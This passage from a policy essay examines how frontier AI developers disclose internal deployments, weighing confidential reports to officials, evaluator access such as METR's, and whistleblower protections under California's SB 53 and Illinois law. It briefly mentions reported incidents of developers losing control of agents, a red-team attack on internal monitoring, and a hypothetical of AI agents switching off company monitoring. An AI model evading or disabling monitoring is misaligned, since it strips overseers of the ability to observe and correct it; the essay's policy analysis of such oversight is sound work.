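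Developers could also do no more than a standard requires. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) admit that developers could treat the paper's proposals as "a ceiling rather than a floor".

### Telling officials in confidence

Bad publicity is the best-documented drawback of candor, and confidential reports avoid most of it. They also keep commercial secrets from rivals and details of safeguards from attackers. California and New York already rely on confidential reports for incidents and for risks from models that only the company's staff use, and the EU's AI Office receives full Model Reports.

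The laws leave the content of the reports on internal use fairly open, and Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap. They would ask developers about the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply, and who governs them. If a company will answer only four questions, they would ask:

- what worrying behavior it monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
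- which safeguards it has in place
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these is the hardest to answer with boilerplate because it requires a percentage. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would see a high-level version, and regulators or trusted outside evaluators would get the details.

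Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify such a report, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because SB 53 requires a published framework against which officials can later compare a company's claims. That seems too optimistic. A written record helps expose a false statement, but an official who reads "we monitor our internal models appropriately" has nothing to compare the statement with, and no journalist or rival will read it.

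The office that receives the reports may not be able to do much either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. The EU's AI Office is better placed, since it can demand more information and access to the model. The factory emissions study found that publication made a difference, but found little sign that reporting privately to an agency did.

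Confidentiality also protects developers less than it seems to, because it hides reports from newspapers but not necessarily from prosecutors. OpenAI told California's Attorney General about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, and his complaint now uses that number. In Illinois, developers must send incident reports directly to the Attorney General, the only person who can sue under the Act. A company's lawyers will probably draft those reports as carefully as public ones. Protecting good-faith incident reports from use in lawsuits might lead developers to report more fully, but it might also let some misconduct go unpunished.

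Letting a trusted evaluator inspect several companies at once may work better than confidential paperwork. Charnock and colleagues describe a recent assessment in which METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published a risk report, so the public learned something from its access. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But both arrangements are voluntary and companies can end them at any time, which gives an evaluator that wants to be invited back a reason to be lenient.

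### Employees who know what the report left out

An audit happens once a year, and officials see what the company sends them. Employees are there when an inconvenient test result arrives, and they know whether it reached the published report. If they can safely speak up, companies take a larger risk by leaving the result out.

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the Act to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this covers reports of misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's framework. Each large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give employees who raise concerns monthly updates on its response, and inform the board every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and should know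 their rights.

The protection is much narrower when the company has broken no law. It then applies only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a danger that is specific, substantial and the result of a catastrophic risk. The Institute notes that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to qualify. New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person. An employee who has to estimate the death toll of an unprecedented event to know whether the law protects them may well say nothing.

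Contractors get no protection from retaliation unless a court treats them as employees. Companies often hire contractors to attack models and test their safety, so some of the people most likely to see bad results are among the least protected. Outside evaluation firms have no protection either. The California Legislature removed contractors from the bill in the same late amendments that made internal risk assessments confidential. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener about the reasons for the late changes, he said he couldn't recall the details.

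A company that retaliates against an employee faces a state fine of up to $10,000, a hundredth of SB 53's usual maximum. The employee can also sue for damages and a court order against the company, and the lawsuit is probably the larger deterrent.

Widening whistleblower protection would cost the state little. Companies would object that contractors could disclose trade secrets, or that staff would report ordinary disagreements as dangers. The law could limit both problems by protecting only reports to officials or to people inside the company, as SB 53 mostly does now. Managers might also show worrying results to fewer people, which would make safety work harder.

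Vague documents weaken whistleblowing too. Suppose an employee learns that AI agents have been switching off the company's monitoring. If the framework promises that monitoring will run whenever agents do, any employee can report the breach. If it promises only "appropriate oversight", the employee probably has no clear violation to report and would have to meet the much harder test for catastrophic risk. Illinois's whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027 and add stronger duties for internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but there won't be a framework to enforce in that state until a year later.
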